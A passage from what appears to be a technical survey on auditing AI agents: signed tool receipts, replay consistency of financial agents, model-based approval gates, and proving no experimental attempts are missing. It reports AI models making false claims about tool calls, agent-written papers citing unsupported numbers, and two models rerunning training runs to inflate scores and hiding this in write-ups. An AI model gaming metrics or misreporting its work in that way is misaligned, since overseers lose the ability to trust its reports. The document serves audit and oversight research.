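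An independent statement may still be irrelevant to the decision. The signed part of an Acta statement contains the kind of evidence, its state, a reference to its subject and an optional time, but nothing from the surrounding receipt. If the approval desk signed a statement about app-9, the vendor could attach it to both att-2 and att-4, and the signature would verify both times. To catch the second use, the shop would have to record which approvals the agent had already used.

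Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 by the strongest adversary it can withstand. An agent's own account gets 0, and logs controlled by its provider get 1. Records in a log with outside witnesses can reach grade 2, because any later change is detectable. Grade 3 requires protection against records that are false when created, for example through hardware that certifies which program produced them. A Sello receipt is closest to grade 2, since the payment service could still sign a false record.

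### Receipts from the agent's own runtime

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, checks what the model tells the user against receipts signed by the runtime, the software that carries out the model's tool calls. Zero-knowledge proofs can establish that a particular model produced an answer, but they are slow, and a model can run correctly and still give a false answer.

After each call, Basu's runtime creates a receipt that records the tool, the digests of the input and output, the number of results, and key facts such as an email's sender. It protects the receipt with an HMAC, a common kind of message authentication code. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but not the HMAC key. In its answer, the model must label the source of each claim and cite the receipt that supports it. If its answer includes a claim that it refunded a customer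 $180 and cites a receipt that does not exist, the runtime can flag the claim before the customer relies on it.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 constructed scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. He inserted a false claim into 1,200 of them, with 200 for each of six types, and left 600 clean. The detection rates were:

| False claim | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
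| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| A fact that differs from the tool's output | 89.1% |
| The wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a fact | 82.3% |
| A web source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

Inferences are harder to catch because the check depends partly on the model labeling its own claims accurately. The paper gives an overall detection rate of 91 percent, but the six types are equally common, so the overall rate should equal the average of their rates, which is about 87 percent. The system wrongly flagged 4 percent of the clean scenarios and added about 12 milliseconds to each response. The best alternative, a small classifier, detected 68 percent of the false claims and had a false alarm rate of 10 percent. The test errors were inserted by a fixed method, and Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler.

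As listed in the paper, the receipt's signature covers the identifier, the tool name, both digests and the time, but not the number of results or the extracted facts. Someone with access to the stored receipts could therefore change a count from 3 to 5 without invalidating the signature, although the paper says this would be detected. A reviewer with the tool's original output could still find the change by checking the output against its signed digest and recounting the results.

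Runtime receipts do not protect the shop from a dishonest vendor. The vendor controls the runtime and its key, so it can sign a receipt for a refund that never happened or delete the receipt for a real one. As with PACE's log, anyone who can verify an HMAC can also forge one. If the shop also had the key, neither side could prove to an outsider which of them had created a receipt.

Moving the signing key to a separate program helps against a compromised agent, but not against the vendor. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) puts a signing proxy between the agent's host and its tool servers and removes the signing secrets from each server's environment before starting it. The proxy distinguishes completed calls, tool errors, requests rejected before execution, and crashes mid-call. It marks a call that crashed as executed but unsuccessful, but a reviewer should treat its outcome as unknown, like an uncertain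 dispatch in PACE.

### Who should sign each record

No single party sees the whole refund run, so the shop needs receipts from several signers:

| Event | Suitable signer | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model proposes a refund | The vendor's runtime | The vendor could alter or omit the proposal |
| The enforcement point denies att-1 | The enforcement point | No outside service received the call |
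| A supervisor approves the refund | The approval desk | The vendor could reuse the approval |
| The payment service pays $180 | The payment service | The service could collude with the vendor |

The denial is the hardest of these events to corroborate because the call never left the vendor's systems. The shop could solve this by running the enforcement point itself, so that the vendor's agent had to send each proposed refund to the shop first. The shop would also have to keep the credentials for the payment service to itself, because an agent that had them could skip the enforcement point and request refunds directly.

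## Replaying financial agents: same decision, different path

A signed receipt doesn't show whether the agent would make the same call if it handled the case again. This matters to a bank that has to explain its decisions or is about to change the agent's model. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) measured this by giving financial agents identical cases several times and comparing the records. It is named after the Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness (DFAH), a framework for such comparisons that Khatchadourian developed at IBM.

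Like PACE's live replay, these tests request new model output each time, so they measure how much an agent's behavior varies, not whether an earlier record is accurate.

### The July 2026 replays

On 23 July 2026, two hosted models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, each worked through 100 invented cases three times. Half of the cases were payment alerts, which the agent could dismiss, investigate or escalate. Its tools checked a sanctions list, fetched the customer's profile and calculated a risk score. The other half were errors in financial data, such as a negative trade price. The agent could repair, escalate or quarantine the record, and some of its tools looked up reference data and past fixes.

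| | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs included | 288 of 300 | 282 of 300 |
| Agreement on the decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Agreement on the tools and their order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Agreement on tools, order, arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Even among cases where all three decisions matched, the tools or their order changed in 66.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra and 68.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.

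All 600 runs finished, but ten left records with a required part missing or invalid. Each of these runs belonged to a different group of three, and Khatchadourian excluded all ten groups, leaving 570 runs in 190 groups. This rule prevents a missing path from counting as an empty one. The exclusions could still make the agents look steadier than they were if unusual runs were more likely to produce faulty records. Claude Sonnet 5 kept 44 of its 50 data-error cases, one fewer than the minimum set in advance, and the paper does not rank the two models.

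### How the agreement measures work

Decision agreement is the share of runs that reached the most common decision. For a case c, the formula is:

`DAR_c = max_y (1/N_c) Σ_r 1[d_cr = y]`

N_c is the number of runs and d_cr is the decision in run r. For each possible decision y, the sum counts the runs that reached it, and the formula keeps the largest share. Path agreement works the same way, with the list of tool calls t_cr in place of the decision:

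`TAR_c = max_t (1/N_c) Σ_r 1[t_cr = t]`

If two of three runs escalate a payment and the third dismisses it, DAR is 2/3. If all three runs took different paths, TAR is 1/3 and the gap between the measures is 1/3. The percentages in the table are averages over the cases in each task, with the two tasks weighted equally.

The gap can also be negative, because each measure uses its own most common value. Three runs might follow an identical path and still split two to one on the decision. If the arguments and results were also identical, a reviewer would look at what happened after the last tool call. The model may have produced a different decision from the same results, or the software may have parsed its answer incorrectly.

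With three runs, neither measure can fall below 1/3, since the most common value must occur at least once. The 45.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 5's full paths is therefore nearer the bottom of the scale than it looks. Let a be the share of cases in which all three full paths matched. Every other case scores at least 1/3, so:

`average ≥ a + (1 − a)/3`

Solving for a gives at most 17.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and about 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. So in most cases, at least one of the three runs differed in its tools, arguments, results or their order.

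Khatchadourian calls decision agreement "determinism" and path agreement "faithfulness". Faithfulness here means only that the agent repeated its observable steps. Those steps may still be incorrect, and the evidence may not support the decision.

### What each level of comparison misses

Two runs can match at one level of detail and differ at the next:

| Level | What must match | A difference it misses |
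|---|---|---|
| Decision | The final label | One run skipped the sanctions check |
| Set of tools | The tools used at least once | One run checked sanctions twice |
| Count of calls | The tools and the number of calls to each | One run applied a fix before validating it |
| Order | The sequence of tool names | The runs looked up different customers |
| Arguments | The sequence, with each call's arguments | The customer's profile changed between runs |
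| Results | The sequence, with arguments and results | A change in the system that no result showed |

In case DQ-003 from the July replays, the runs used the same tools in the same order but retrieved different history. The runs would look identical in a log of only tool names, even though the agent had different information.

In these tests, a tool's result depended only on its arguments and on fixed data. The drop in agreement from 69.4 to 51.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra therefore came from what the agent asked for, not from data that changed between runs. Some of the drop may be harmless, because the comparison puts arguments in canonical form but still counts a search phrase with one word changed as a different argument.

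Another case, DQ-030, comes from earlier tests of Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Run | Tools, in order | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Past fixes, reference data, escalation to a person | Escalate |
| 2 | Reference data, past fixes | Escalate |
| 3 | Past fixes, reference data | Escalate |

Decision agreement is 100 percent and path agreement is 1/3. Runs 2 and 3 differ only in the order of two lookups, which may not matter. The more important difference is that only run 1 called the tool for passing the case to a person. In a live system, a person would see the case after runs 2 and 3 only if another program acted on the label "escalate".

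Exact matching treats nearly identical paths as mismatches. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also separates outcomes from paths, but its path measures allow partial matches. One compares how often each type of action occurs. The other counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another, divided by the length of the longer sequence. For the three runs of DQ-030, the frequency measure gives about 0.87 (using base-2 logarithms) and the sequence measure gives 0.33. The same agent can look fairly steady or very unsteady depending on the measure, so a path agreement figure means little unless the measure is named.

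A bank could respond by checking every case in which the decision stayed the same and the path changed, but for the July models that would mean reviewing more than half of the cases. The reason to store arguments and results is that a reviewer cannot recover them later. However, *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), which sets out the DFAH framework, acknowledges that nobody has tested whether richer records shorten debugging or improve reviewers' decisions.

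### Why the number of repeats matters

The framework paper also uses a stricter measure, the share of cases in which every run matched. Suppose an agent escalates a certain payment with probability 0.9 and dismisses it with probability 0.1, independently each time. The chance that k runs all agree is:

`0.9^k + 0.1^k`

The chance that all runs agree is 73 percent for three runs and 43 percent for eight. The agent is equally variable in both cases, but the rarer decision has more chances to appear in eight runs. The framework paper's records contain 319 groups of three runs and 250 groups of eight, so the rates of complete agreement for the two group sizes are not directly comparable.

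The share of runs with the most common decision depends less on the number of runs. For the same agent, the expected share is 91 percent with three runs and 90 percent with eight. The number of runs matters more when behavior varies widely. An agent that never repeats a path scores 1/3 with three runs and 1/8 with eight.

Neither measure shows whether reruns match the run on record, which is what an auditor usually wants to know. If the recorded run dismissed a payment and two reruns escalated it, decision agreement is 2/3, even though neither rerun reproduced the recorded decision. For this reason, an earlier version of the framework compared every run with the first one. That method would give 1/3 here, because it counts the first run as matching itself. For older hosted models, the choice of method changed the scores for matching both the decision and the tool order by 2.3 to 5.3 percentage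 points.

### Older models and model updates

The earlier tests cover 4,157 runs by eight configurations, each including a model, its settings and its tools. Decision agreement and path agreement differed by at most 0.1 percentage points for four models run locally at temperature zero with a fixed seed, by 5.0 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and by 21.0 points for Claude Sonnet 4. In the framework paper, one older configuration made the same decision in every run in 84 percent of cases but used the same tool sequence in every run in only 26 percent.

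Across the eight configurations, all decisions matched in 627 groups, but the tool sequence varied in 122 of these. In 17 groups only the order changed, in 58 the agent called the same tools a different number of times, and in 47 it used different tools. In 36 of those 47, the difference involved a control or an action, including one sanctions check. Khatchadourian did not specify which tools each case required, so these differences may be skipped controls or optional extras.

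Local models can repeat themselves exactly under controlled conditions. In a separate test, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5 each handled 50 account-reconciliation cases eight times with fixed seeds. All 792 eligible runs had the same decision, final text and full path as the others in their group. But every case required the same four lookups, so the test mainly showed that the recording software worked. When Khatchadourian cut the local groups in the earlier tests from eight runs to three, the gaps between decision and path agreement stayed almost the same, so the number of repeats does not explain the contrast between local and hosted models. That contrast could come from the models or from their settings.

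An agent that gives consistent results today may still fail to reproduce last month's decision. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, reports a credit experiment in which a routine model refresh moved an applicant's score by 0.0092. That was enough to cross the lender's threshold, so an auditor with only the refreshed model could not reproduce the earlier denial. Running the new model 100 times would not help, since the runs could all produce the same decision and still not match the recorded one. Naming the model version in the run manifest is necessary but may not be sufficient because, as Han notes, a fixed version of a hosted model does not preserve the rest of the provider's environment.

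### Deleting calls from the record

Repeated runs can also appear to agree because the recorder made the same omission every time. Khatchadourian tested this with 48 executions, in 16 groups of repeats, on a local computer. The test removed calls from copies of the records and then applied three checks:

| Check | Altered records flagged |
|---|---|
| Path agreement between repeats | None |
| List of required tool names | 24 of 48 |
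| Comparison with the dispatcher's record | 48 of 48 |

Path agreement remained perfect because the altered records in each group were still identical. Leaving a step out of the records can also raise agreement. Suppose the refund agent looks up a photograph of the damaged item in two runs out of three, and the runs are otherwise the same. Path agreement is 2/3, but it rises to 100 percent if the recorder drops every photograph lookup.

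The required-name check compares each record with a list of tools the task requires. It is easy to run because it needs no second record, but it misses a lost call if the call was optional, or if the agent called a required tool twice and the recorder kept only one of the calls. A refund record that had lost the duplicate $180 payment would pass, because `issue_refund` would still appear in it.

The dispatcher is the part of the software that carries out the agent's calls, so it has its own list of what it executed. Comparing the two lists exposed every altered record without any knowledge of the task. But both lists came from the same process, so the experiment did not test fully independent evidence. A crash or a shared bug could damage both lists, and whoever runs the process could edit both. The dispatcher would also have no entry for a call that bypassed it. For the refund shop, a receipt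 from the payment service would be stronger evidence.

### Denials without a judge

Some enforcement points, or gates, use an AI model to judge each proposed call instead of applying fixed rules. Khatchadourian tested two of these gates on banking tasks from tau2-bench, an open-source benchmark of customer-service agents. In the main comparison, an agent attempted 90 tasks three times under each of three arrangements: structural checks alone, a gate whose model wrote an explanation with its decision, and a gate whose model returned only a choice and probabilities. After a denial, the agent could try to recover, up to a limit.

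Compared with structural checks alone, the explaining gate reduced the agent's task completion rate by 15.1 percentage points, and the choice-only gate reduced it by 20.1 points. These figures cover only tasks whose outcomes are all known. In the whole banking study, 47 of 1,080 outcomes are missing. Even if every missing outcome in the main comparison had favored the gates, the completion rates would still have been 12.2 and 16.3 points lower.

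Most runs that used up their recovery tries did so without a judge rejecting any call. The gates had a limit on input size, and when the material for a decision exceeded it, the gate denied the call without running the judge model. In one gated arrangement, 71 runs used up their recovery tries, and the size limit accounted for every denial in 67 of them. In the other arrangement, the same was true of 57 of 108 runs, bringing the total to 124 of 179, or 69 percent.

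The agent received the same generic feedback whether a judge objected to its proposal or the input was too large. An objection might require a different action or more evidence, while an oversized input must be shortened. An agent that cannot tell which problem occurred may keep changing a proposal that no judge has examined, and each new try usually makes the conversation longer.

If the shop's gate denied a refund because the chat history was too long, a record containing only "denied" would suggest to reviewers that the refund broke a rule. A reviewer who shortened the history and ran the judge on it might get "allowed" and conclude that the judge was inconsistent, although the gate had never sent it the original request. As with a policy that fails to load, the record needs to identify the component that denied the call. It should also include the input size, the limit in force and whether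 the gate called the judge.

### Reproducing a model's verdict

When a judge did make the decision, its answer could depend on details that an audit record might leave out. In one selected case, an agent proposed to let a customer use an expired referral offer. The choice-only gate approved 18 of 20 requests when the input included the agent's reasoning, but only 1 of 20 after the researcher removed it. The cause is uncertain because this is a single case and removing the reasoning also shortened the input. Still, a reviewer who had kept the policy and the proposed call but not the agent's reasoning would probably have obtained the opposite verdict.

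Formatting may also affect decisions. Another test reversed the order of JSON fields and added spaces without changing the data. After adjustment for ordinary variation between repeats, the choice-only gate changed its decisions 8.3 percentage points more often than the explaining gate. The 95 percent interval runs from 0 to 17.5 points, so the difference could be negligible. However, a canonical form would treat the two versions as identical, so no one could tell from a digest of that form which version the judge received. Storing the exact bytes of the request is safer for a model-based gate.

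A consistent judge isn't necessarily a good one. Khatchadourian gave both gates 108 constructed situations, three times each, and compared their answers with labels derived from written rules:

| | Explaining gate | Choice-only gate |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between repeats | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Answers that matched the rules | 82.6% | 54.5% |
| Situations with the same wrong answer all three times | 9 | 46 |
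| Calls allowed despite missing evidence | 6 of 107 | 36 of 108 |

The choice-only gate was more repeatable but much less accurate. No independent experts checked the labels, but the difference is large. Han found an extreme case in credit applications, where a system was perfectly reproducible but no longer distinguished between applicants. A refund agent that denied every request would likewise have perfect decision agreement.

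### Defects in the study's own records

While revising the DFAH papers, Khatchadourian found several errors in the older records:

| Recorded | Actual |
|---|---|
| A decision such as "escalate" | In some runs, possibly a default label, stored because the parser could not find a decision |
| Temperature of zero for two Claude models | The request omitted the temperature, so the provider's default applied |
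| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4 |
| `faithfulness_score` | Whether the decision matched the label the author had assigned to the case |
| No tool output for some runs | A logging error had overwritten the output |

The default labels are the most serious of these problems for a study of agreement. If the parser couldn't read three answers and stored "escalate" for each, the record would show a unanimous decision that the agent never made. The replacement parser records such failures, but the old logs don't mark the affected runs, so nobody can count them. Khatchadourian instead calculated how many false matches would overturn a result. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the gap between decision and path agreement would disappear if 16 of the 300 decisions were false matches.

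Leaving the overwritten outputs out of the average would have made the agents' use of evidence look more consistent than it was, because outputs were missing more often from groups in which the decisions differed. The paper therefore drops that measure. It also excludes 2,612 runs of a portfolio-management task because the author's totals and labels for it were inconsistent.

The model's name was easier to correct because the records also contained its exact identifier, `claude-opus-4-20250514`. They contained nothing similar for the default labels. Storing the model's complete answer next to the parsed decision would have let the author apply a corrected parser to the old runs.

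Outsiders can recompute the older agreement figures from published decisions and tool names, and the call-deletion results from a separate set of published records. For the July replays, only summary figures are public. The author keeps the complete captures, including the DQ-003 example, and the records of the banking study private.

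## Showing that no attempt is missing from a reported result

In the July replays, Khatchadourian left out 30 of 600 runs and published that number, so readers can judge how much the exclusions might matter. Popular evaluation software rarely provides such a count. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) examined 50 code repositories for training and evaluating agents in *Rollout Cards*, and found that none reports the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside its main score. Of the 51 scoring methods in these repositories (one had two), 31 dropped failures without a visible count, 11 included them in the score, and 9 logged them elsewhere.

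Suppose the refund shop's vendor plans 50 test refunds and reports that its agent handled 95 percent of them correctly. (In an experiment, an attempt is one try at a planned task, which can include many tool calls.) The vendor's records show 38 correct refunds out of 40, and the other ten attempts are missing. If all ten failed, the true rate is 38/50, or 76 percent. If all ten succeeded, it is 48/50, or 96 percent. For N planned attempts, n recorded attempts and s recorded successes, the range is:

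`s/N ≤ true rate ≤ (s + N − n)/N`

The shop can calculate this range only if it knows N, and the 40 records do not contain that number.

### Choosing which results to report

Attempts can go missing by accident, but people also leave some out because of their results. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' votes, let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

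Even if 27 versions were equally good, their measured scores would differ by chance. If those differences were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would average about 20 points above the true level. Meta's versions were not identical, so a high score could also come from a better model. But a reader who sees one score and doesn't know about the other 26 cannot allow for this effect.

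*When Guardrails Look Effective* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) measured how far a selected result fell when it was rerun. In a simulated hotel market, a buyer agent and a seller agent negotiated bookings with and without two marketplace rules. One rule stopped the seller from asking about the buyer's budget and alternatives. The other stopped it from forcing optional extras into the basic package. Zhu and Chang picked the four buyers, out of 30, for whom the rules seemed to raise welfare (the combined gain of buyer and seller) the most. Their average increase was 229 units. After three new runs for each buyer and condition, it fell to 37.6 units, with a 95 percent interval from −34.2 to 109.3.

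Agents can select results in this way too. Epoch AI, a research organization, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a new technique for training language models and gave each 3,000 hours of GPU time. According to *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), both models reran nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless technique more chances to look good. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's left them out. The transcripts showed, as the write-ups did not, that both models had recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores.

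### Keeping enough evidence to recompute a number

Zhu and Chang (2026) followed the hotel study with *CLAIMRECEIPT*, which presents a record format for experiments and a program that verifies the records. They distinguish coverage from sufficiency. Coverage here means that the records include every planned attempt, and sufficiency means that a reviewer can recompute the reported number from the evidence the researchers kept. The vendor's 95 percent has sufficiency because 38/40 is calculated correctly, but it lacks coverage because the 40 attempts don't include all those planned.

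The formal condition for sufficiency is:

`for all τ₁, τ₂: φ_E(τ₁) = φ_E(τ₂) ⇒ c(τ₁) = c(τ₂)`

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are any two possible runs, E is the set of fields kept, φ_E(τ) is the evidence those fields retain from run τ, and c(τ) is the claim's true value in that run. In words, if two runs would leave the same evidence, the claim must have the same value in both. Otherwise no calculation on that evidence can give the right value for both runs.

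In the hotel market, the welfare from a completed booking is `W = V − C − o`. V is what the package is worth to the buyer, C is what it costs the seller, and o is the value of the buyer's best alternative. The price cancels out because it only moves money from one side to the other. With invented amounts, two bookings could look like this:

| | Booking A | Booking B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Offer of $200, accepted | Offer of $200, accepted |
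| Seller's cost | $120 | $120 |
| Buyer's alternative | $20 | $20 |
| Buyer's private value | $250 | $230 |
| Welfare | $110 | $90 |

The transcripts are identical but the welfare differs, so a transcript is not enough evidence for a welfare figure. Storing "welfare: $110" next to the transcript would not help, because a reviewer could not check it.

ClaimReceipt covers 12 kinds of claim. Six are economic claims about a single transaction, such as whether the sale went through, the seller's profit and the welfare. Two concern whether each marketplace rule was really applied. The last four concern the whole experiment:

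- whether the seller responds to its incentives as intended
- whether the two groups differ only in the rules under test
- whether the result is stable across repeats
- whether the accounts are complete and a reviewer can recompute them

Zhu and Chang compared how many of the 12 claims different kinds of evidence determine:

| Evidence kept | Claims determined |
|---|---|
| Outcome figures | 0 |
| Transcript and outcomes | 0 |
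| Ordinary signed receipts | 0 |
| Transaction receipts, with private data opened | 6 |
| Full ClaimReceipt records | 12 |

The zeros are partly due to a strict definition. A transcript can show that a buyer accepted an offer, but ClaimReceipt counts a sale as verified only if the acceptance follows from the buyer's private values and the stated choice procedure. The researchers also wrote the list of fields that each claim needs, so the full format was guaranteed to score 12. They removed each of 13 groups of fields in turn, and every removal left at least one claim undetermined. This confirms that the program follows the list, but the test could not reveal a necessary field that the list omits.

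A reviewer also needs to know which attempt a number came from. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) labeled 256 numerical claims in 18 papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A check that only searched the files for the same value accepted 87 to 95 percent of these numbers. Inserting values directly from the result files, with a reference to the run, would avoid most such errors.

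The scoring rule is also part of the evidence. Masters and colleagues found that the same outputs had a pass rate of 34.2 percent on MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, under one definition of a pass and 13.3 percent under another. They propose publishing each score with a list of the records and fields that the calculation used or left out.

### From the experiment manifest to the final receipt

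No single receipt can establish coverage, because coverage is a property of the whole set. ClaimReceipt therefore fixes the set before the first result exists:

1. One key holder signs an experiment manifest. It lists every assignment, meaning a particular buyer under a particular condition, with a repeat number if there are several. It also fixes the retry policy, the versions of the prompts and software, and the planned analysis.
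2. An outside service timestamps the manifest's digest.
3. A second key holder signs a ticket for each assignment before the model runs.
4. The software runs the assignment and keeps all attempts in order, including failed ones.
5. The second key holder signs a final receipt, which identifies the manifest and the assignment, gives the final status, and contains the digest of the previous receipt.
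6. The verifier matches the final receipts to the tickets and the manifest.

An invented experiment might leave these records:

| Assignment | Ticket | Attempts kept | Final receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1, no rules | Yes | Offer accepted | Yes |
| Buyer 1, both rules | Yes | Unreadable offer; retry accepted | Yes |
| Buyer 2, no rules | Yes | None | None |

The third ticket has no final receipt, so the verifier knows that a result is missing. In the second row, the retry belongs to the same assignment as the failed attempt, which shows that the sale took two attempts. If the software had discarded the failed attempt before recording anything, the tickets would not reveal it, because each assignment has only one ticket however many attempts it takes.

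Rerunning a failed attempt can be legitimate if the researchers decide beforehand what justifies a rerun and publish the number of reruns. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), the researchers reran an attempt if the test setup, not the agent, had decided its outcome. Each rerun used a clean account with the same configuration, task and repeat number, and its result replaced the original. The paper gives the number of reruns and exclusions for each configuration, out of 882 runs, so a reader could question a configuration with far more reruns than the others.

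Exclusion rules can also hide the failures that a study is supposed to measure. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) tests a statistical method for estimating how many actions are missing from a set of incomplete logs. One of its rules excludes any run with an empty log file, but the file may be empty because every entry was lost. The study's registration therefore requires a second coverage figure, which counts every planned run missing from the main test as not covered. The refund vendor could likewise publish 38/50 beside 38/40.

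### Pass, Invalid and Inconclusive

The ClaimReceipt verifier gives each claim about the experiment its own verdict. Pass means the evidence meets the criterion in the manifest. Invalid means a known fault rules out the claimed interpretation. Inconclusive means evidence is missing or too imprecise to decide.

The hotel study has an example of each kind of problem. In the original experiment, the two marketplace rules seemed to raise welfare by 87.4, 35.0 and 28.8 units with small, medium and large versions of the Qwen2.5 model. But Zhu and Chang noticed that sellers under the rules also used a different offer format, and their buyers chose by a different procedure. When both groups shared one format and one procedure, the changes were +7.2, −13.9 and +23.8. The original comparison is Invalid because it mixed the effects of the rules and the format, and more runs of the same design would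 not separate them.

The average increase of 37.6 units for the four selected buyers is Inconclusive because the interval around it includes both a loss and a large gain. A bigger experiment might settle the question. Neither verdict means that the rules have no effect.

Failure to verify a number is a reason to look further, but it doesn't show that the number is false or that there was misconduct. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that certifies a number only when it can identify the matching result in the agent's files. Human reviewers agreed with 78 of the program's 85 certifications, but they also traced most of the numbers it had not certified, 72 percent in one sample and 57 percent in another.

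Each claim has its own verdict, so a weak result can still be partly usable. A researcher may report what happened in the hotel market if the two groups followed the same protocol and the accounts are complete. The researcher also needs a Pass for the seller's incentives and for stability, and evidence that the rules were applied, to say that the rules caused a change in welfare.

### The test on 1,392 old records

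Zhu and Chang froze the specification before writing the verifier, then ran it on 1,392 records from the hotel study. They had already reached five verdicts by hand:

| Part of the study | Question | Manual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original comparison | Did only the rules differ? | Invalid |
| Corrected comparison | Did only the rules differ? | Pass |
| Repeated runs | Was the effect stable? | Inconclusive |
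| Different seller instructions | Did the seller respond to its incentives? | Inconclusive |
| Scripted sellers | Were the accounts complete? | Pass |

The verifier reproduced all five. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because a program that gave each question one fixed answer in every case would match four of them. The same two researchers produced the manual verdicts and the verifier, so a mistake in their criteria would appear in both. To show that the verifier does not always abstain on incentives and stability, they gave it two artificial cases with clear effects, and it returned Pass for both.

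The replays matched the records exactly. In 600 records, a fixed script had played the seller, and the verifier reproduced everything from the seller's policy through the offer and the buyer's choice to the economic figures. For the other 792, it started from the recorded output and reproduced the later steps. Fixed menus had produced 210 of those outputs, and a model had produced the other 582. As with the refund denial, the verifier did not call the model again.

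The researchers also planted 11 faults, and the verifier returned the expected result for each. In one case, the records listed a marketplace rule as on but contained no sign that the software had enforced it. In another, the analysis counted repeated runs of one buyer as different buyers. The fault most relevant to hidden retries was a later attempt that concealed an earlier one. The verifier returned Invalid for the stability claim in that case, but returned Pass for a similar retry when the records kept both attempts.

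Eight harmless changes, such as extra spaces, reordered JSON fields and a receipt delivered twice, caused no false alarms. Even if these had been a random sample of harmless changes, so few tests could not rule out a false alarm rate as high as 31 percent. The researchers chose both the faults and the harmless changes themselves, so the results mainly show that the program follows its specification.

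None of this tested whether the manifests covered every attempt. The researchers reconstructed the manifests for the old experiments after the runs had finished, so an attempt missing from the reported result could be missing from the manifest too.

### Withholding evidence from 30 new attempts

To test coverage, Zhu and Chang ran a new experiment with 15 buyers, each once without the marketplace rules and once with both. They signed the manifest and issued all 30 tickets before calling the model. Buyers accepted 24 offers and rejected 6. The researchers then ran the verifier on the full set of evidence and on two incomplete versions:

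| | Everything available | Last receipt withheld | Private data withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Pass | Inconclusive | Pass |
| Same protocol in both groups | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Complete accounts | Pass | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Descriptive results | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |

Without the last receipt, the remaining 29 still formed a valid chain, because removing the end of a chain doesn't break the earlier links. The missing receipt was detectable only because the manifest listed 30 assignments.

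A report should give the number of missing attempts along with an Inconclusive verdict, because the verdict alone does not show how serious the gap is. If the withheld receipt recorded a sale, the reviewer would have 23 sales in 29 records and could calculate that the true rate was between 76.7 and 80 percent. If it recorded a rejection, the range would be 80 to 83.3 percent. In both cases, the records would still support a claim that buyers accepted at least 75 percent of the offers, but they would not if 20 receipts were missing.

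The private data included evidence such as the buyers' values and limits, encrypted so that only a designated auditor could read it. Without this data, a reviewer could still confirm that all 30 attempts had final receipts. But the six economic claims and the two claims about applying the rules became inconclusive, as the researchers had predicted in a document they froze beforehand. The public receipts included a figure for the seller's profit, but the verifier did not accept it because checking it requires the private values that determine whether the buyer should have accepted the offer.

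A company could therefore publish proof of coverage while giving its customers' private details only to an auditor. The company would still need rules on who may open the data and when to delete it.

Creating the ticket and receipt took 428 microseconds per transaction, or 0.021 percent of the two seconds that the model took. The records took up 9.9 KB per transaction: 2.64 KB for the public receipt, 6.21 KB for the encrypted evidence and 1.05 KB for the ticket. At that size, a million attempts would need about 9.9 GB. An auditor could verify one transaction in a median of 734 microseconds. All the key holders' software ran locally, so having a separate organization issue tickets over a network would add some delay.

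### Attempts that never received a ticket

In this experiment, one operator held every key. The operator could have run many attempts privately, picked the buyers with the best results and then signed a manifest that listed only those buyers. If the operator copied the old outputs into the new records, every ticket would have a receipt and the verifier would return Pass.

OpenTimestamps, a service that anchors digests in the Bitcoin blockchain, recorded the manifest 5 milliseconds before the operator issued the first ticket. This outside timestamp is evidence that the manifest existed by then, but it does not rule out earlier runs of the model. Zhu and Chang accept that the system cannot detect attempts that were never ticketed, so each Pass for coverage applies only to ticketed attempts.

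Zhao and colleagues prove that if the operator writes all the records and can leave out an attempt, those records never meet the sufficiency condition for the claim that nothing is missing, whatever their format. For every history in which the claim is true, there is another with one extra, hidden attempt that makes it false. Both histories leave the same records, so a verifier that reads only those records must return the same verdict for both, and a Pass would be wrong for the second. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints do not help, since they cover only the submitted records.

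Other fields have the same difficulty. *Omission-Safe Conditional Contracts for Evidence-Closed CI Qualification* (2026) describes it in automated software testing, where a dishonest collector can leave out a record before anyone makes an inventory. *MemStrata* (2026) counts every case in its benchmark tests, but notes that this cannot stop someone from choosing favorable results outside the test software.

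An independent ticket issuer would help more if it also kept the test cases secret until it issued the tickets, because the operator could not try the cases beforehand. For a hosted model, the provider's usage records could provide independent evidence. If the manifest lists 30 attempts and the provider recorded calls for 45, the operator has to explain the difference. The hotel experiment used a model with downloadable weights, which an operator can run without leaving records at any outside company.

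Researchers can also choose a test that nobody could have run in advance. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its datasets, 11 configurations, exclusion rules, thresholds and criteria for including future models on 25 March 2026. Six models released later met the criteria. The researchers could not have chosen favorable configurations by testing those models first, because the models did not exist at registration. However, registration does not stop a researcher from running the whole test twice after a model's release and reporting only one set of results.

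### Whether other people would reach the same verdicts

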